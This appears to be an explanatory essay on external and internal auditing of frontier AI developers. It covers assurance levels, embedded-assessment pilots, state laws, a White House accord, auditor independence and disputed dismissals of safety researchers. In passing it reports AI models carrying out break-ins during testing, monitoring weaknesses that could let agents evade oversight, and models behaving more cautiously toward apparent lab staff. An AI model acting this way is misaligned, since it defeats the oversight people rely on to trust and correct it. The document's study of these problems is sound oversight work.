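At the time of the review, Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but METR was right to suspect that the model had misbehaved in undetected ways. In its 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, because otherwise a claim to have found none would not be very convincing.

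## Audits and assessments inside AI developers

A company that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them. Only its internal records can show which. Those records are also needed to check whether staff followed the release procedure, who closed a security alert and why, and whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. Outsiders need access to the company to check these things, and a few began to get it in 2026.

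### How a sound finding can mislead

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its governance, its computing hardware and the models it uses only internally. They worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company as a whole, and describe four ways this can happen.

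The auditor may have examined an unrepresentative system. A developer runs many systems at once, including training snapshots, research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, so even a flawless audit of ChatGPT would probably have given no warning of it.

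Settings also change after an audit. Staff can add a tool, loosen a filter or send some users to a different model, any of which can make the system more dangerous even though the main model's files stay the same. Something similar happened with the 737 MAX, when officials set pilot training requirements after evaluating a much milder version of the flight software than the one airlines received.

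A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one chat may still help someone who spreads the request over several chats, or may cause harm once software lets it take dozens of actions in a row. An auditor can also overestimate risk, because strong controls may keep the risk from an alarming model low.

An auditor may check the wrong security boundary. A developer can protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring while leaving its training systems or the model's files exposed. A thief who copies the files gets the model without the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues say at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

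These examples are good evidence that a narrow audit can mislead, but not that a company-wide audit would be accurate. Nobody had carried out a full audit of this kind at a frontier developer when Brundage and colleagues wrote. Many of them also work for organisations that might do these audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

An auditor can better judge how far to believe a company's document if they know who wrote it and what incentives that person had.

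### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. The last column shows when they thought, as of January 2026, each level would be feasible.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, the company's written assurances | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
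| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

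By one very rough estimate, an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. The dates for the top two levels assumed large investments in research, because nobody yet had the technical means to rule out deception by a determined company.

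The step from the first level to the second matters most for now. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they repeat some of its tests, read release checklists and records of how staff handled alerts, and ask people in different departments how decisions are really made. They also check that the model they examine is the one in use. They could then report, for example, that staff had followed the release procedure for a particular model, which readers of system cards currently have to take on trust.

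Level 2 auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They would have a good chance of catching careless work or a developer that had published only its favourable results, but they could easily miss a fraud like Volkswagen's. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples of Level 1.

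### The 2026 pilots

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can be safer for the developer than remote access, because sensitive material stays on its premises. Assessors can also more easily ask follow-up questions and test a fix on the live system.

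Assessors from METR and Redwood Research carried out three early assessments, two of internal monitoring and one of an incident. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the second.

| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July 21 to August 11 | OpenAI, July and August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | One from METR | One each from METR and Redwood | Two from METR, one from Redwood |
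| Time | Three weeks | Three weeks | Six days on site |
| Subject | Part of the system for monitoring internal AI agents | The system for monitoring internal AI agents | The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in |
| Main limits | One assessor and a narrow scope | Only a broad public summary, which OpenAI could redact | No way to query the model involved or to reach infrastructure data directly |

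In both monitoring pilots, one or two assessors took no more than three weeks to find previously unknown weaknesses that could have let AI agents avoid monitoring. This is good evidence that inside access is worth having, but much weaker evidence of how many weaknesses remain, especially at Anthropic, where the assessor tested only part of the system.

The public learned less from the assessments than the companies did. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a summary. They could not reveal where OpenAI had redacted it. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

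### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too.

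Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer that refuses a request for information should have to give the assessors its reasons. If a serious problem remains unresolved, the assessors should be able to take it to the board and, as the practice matures, to the government.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on November 16, describes narrower arrangements. Zvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has about six weeks to judge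 the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

If all six of Apollo's people work full-time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, up from nine for the two monitoring pilots together.

Transluce's work is the most relevant to whether OpenAI tests its models well, because it covers the tests themselves. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would examine how test results inform release decisions. That would be rare direct evidence on whether good testing and good governance go together. However, Transluce won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

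Zvi welcomes the assessments but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often choose which staff the assessors meet and approve who is on the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support the complaint about OpenAI choosing which staff assessors meet.

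The choice of interviewees can decide what an assessor learns. Suppose five people in a department of 100 know about a serious problem and would mention it if asked. An assessor who interviews 20 people at random has a 68% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company chooses the interviewees, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%, and the assessor cannot tell what it is.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This excludes rumours from the report, but also the kind of evidence that is hardest to get from outside. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

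OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. A cautious start is reasonable for a company letting outsiders see its most valuable secrets, but these terms fall well short of employee-like access.

Even an assessor with full access couldn't be sure how a model behaves with the public. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the head of Transluce describes research in which models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but an assessor using an employee's account might see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

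### What an internal audit team would check

Outside assessors are present only for limited periods, so large companies in other industries also employ internal auditors, who check controls they do not run themselves. Internal auditors can report problems to the board as well as to managers.

An internal auditor at an AI developer could check a list of every training run and test to see which ones the monitoring covered. At OpenAI, this would have exposed the hacking tests that ran without chain-of-thought monitoring. At Anthropic, a similar check of the biological weapons filters could have found the contractors' chats that ran without them. The auditor could also compare the file that testers received with the one that customers use, and confirm that engineers had made the repairs they promised after earlier incidents.

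Alerts deserve particular attention because staff at both companies dismissed or discounted valid ones. An auditor could trace what people did about a random sample of closed alerts. If staff had wrongly closed 5% of alerts, an auditor who could recognise every mistake would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60. This is a modest amount of work and doesn't require any new science.

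Internal auditors know the company better than external auditors can, but their employer decides their pay and promotion. This can put them under heavy pressure, as it did Boeing employees who carried out delegated safety checks. Outsiders therefore have more reason to trust an internal audit if an external auditor can read the files and repeat some of the checks.

Six companies have agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to set up something close to internal audit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a team that would check whether controls work and whether staff have fixed known problems. But in December the White House described the team's job as monitoring model safety. If the same people run the monitoring and judge how well it works, the company won't really have an internal audit.

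### What the laws and pledges require

Rules for frontier developers differ in whether they require tests, processes or someone to check them.

| Rule or pledge | Tests | Processes | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model evaluations, some by independent outsiders | A written framework for managing risk | Outside evaluators test models |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly left to the developer | A published safety framework and reports to the state on risks from internal use | State bodies can verify claims; no yearly outside audit |
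| Illinois's SB 315 | Mostly left to the developer | A published framework, including how the developer uses outside assessors | A yearly independent audit of compliance |
| White House accord | Monitoring of abilities and alignment | Internal controls, a team to check them and a board committee | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |

The EU Code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Of the four, it most clearly requires outsiders to test the model. An evaluator could meet that requirement without learning much about how the company is run.

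*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This is useful because outsiders otherwise hear very little about models that never go on sale. But SB 53 doesn't cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, according to Brundage and colleagues, so compliance with it is a poor guide to how a company handles them.

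Illinois went further than California by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, not whether its framework is strict enough. A company with a lax framework might therefore pass, just as a company that sets itself low standards can earn an ISO certificate. A yearly audit could still show whether staff follow what the company has published, which ratings based on public documents can't.

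The accord, signed on September 29, 2026, covers the widest range of checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four layers: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

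*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

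The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet both deadlines before an outsider has checked anything. OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That claim is fair, but much of the assessment work concerns how models behave, whereas the accord's outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the company's controls work.

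Courts may learn more than invited assessors do. ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. Those are only allegations, but a court can order a company to hand over documents that it would never show an invited assessor.

### Who pays, and who is qualified

Companies usually pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares these auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could take its business to a competitor. Scholl expects private AI auditors to apply the minimum standards while competing on speed and price.

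One remedy is to assign auditors at random. Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve auditing methods, but the Gujarat trial, which combined random assignment with bonuses for accuracy, suggests otherwise. Doing the same for AI would require a way to check auditors' accuracy, which is much harder for a safety argument than for chimney emissions.

Assessors can also protect their independence by refusing the developer's money. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its incident review, as is its usual policy. But it still needed OpenAI to grant it access, and an assessor that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Their third level would also require someone other than the audited company to fund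 the audit.

The accord doesn't resolve any of this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what independence means. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and could profit from stricter rules, but the objection is valid, because two companies could keep the same promise while one hires a demanding auditor and the other a lenient one.

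Assessors who work inside a company make friends there. Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Charnock and colleagues point out that banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on site. That comparison only partly answers the concern, because those inspectors work under laws that companies can't renegotiate. Rotating the assessors would help, but it would remove people who had learned how the company's systems work.

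There are also too few assessors. METR has taken part in all three early assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded work may take people away from testing models before release. They expect demand to produce more evaluators over time, which is plausible but won't help much with deadlines a few weeks away. AI can't fully make up for the shortage yet, since the assessors in the six-day review found that the AI agents they used for analysis were often unreliable.

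A hurried auditor is more likely to tick boxes. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Records from the Texas City refinery support this view, because they included signatures for equipment checks that nobody had done. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors set their own criteria and change the scope when something looks wrong. That freedom would make box-ticking harder, but a company that controls the scope can refuse to allow it.

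### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face review. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave, verbally and without details, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. Balesni reports a complaint about talking too much to outside safety groups, and denies leaking the company's secrets.

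OpenAI says its dismissal of three safety researchers had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. According to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, an investigation found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they described in their public letter. The company also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith.

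Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep personnel matters private, and the researchers could have broken a rule while sincerely trying to help METR. Korbak also feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to cooperate less with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR within about six weeks, which counts against that fear, although the agreement covers less than METR had proposed.

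The dismissals could make assessments less informative even if they were fully justified. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers worried the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement. Employees who don't know what they can tell an assessor without it counting as a leak will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they may share and letting an independent board committee review disputed cases.

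The November terms may make this problem worse, because if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. By contrast, METR could contact employees privately when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025.
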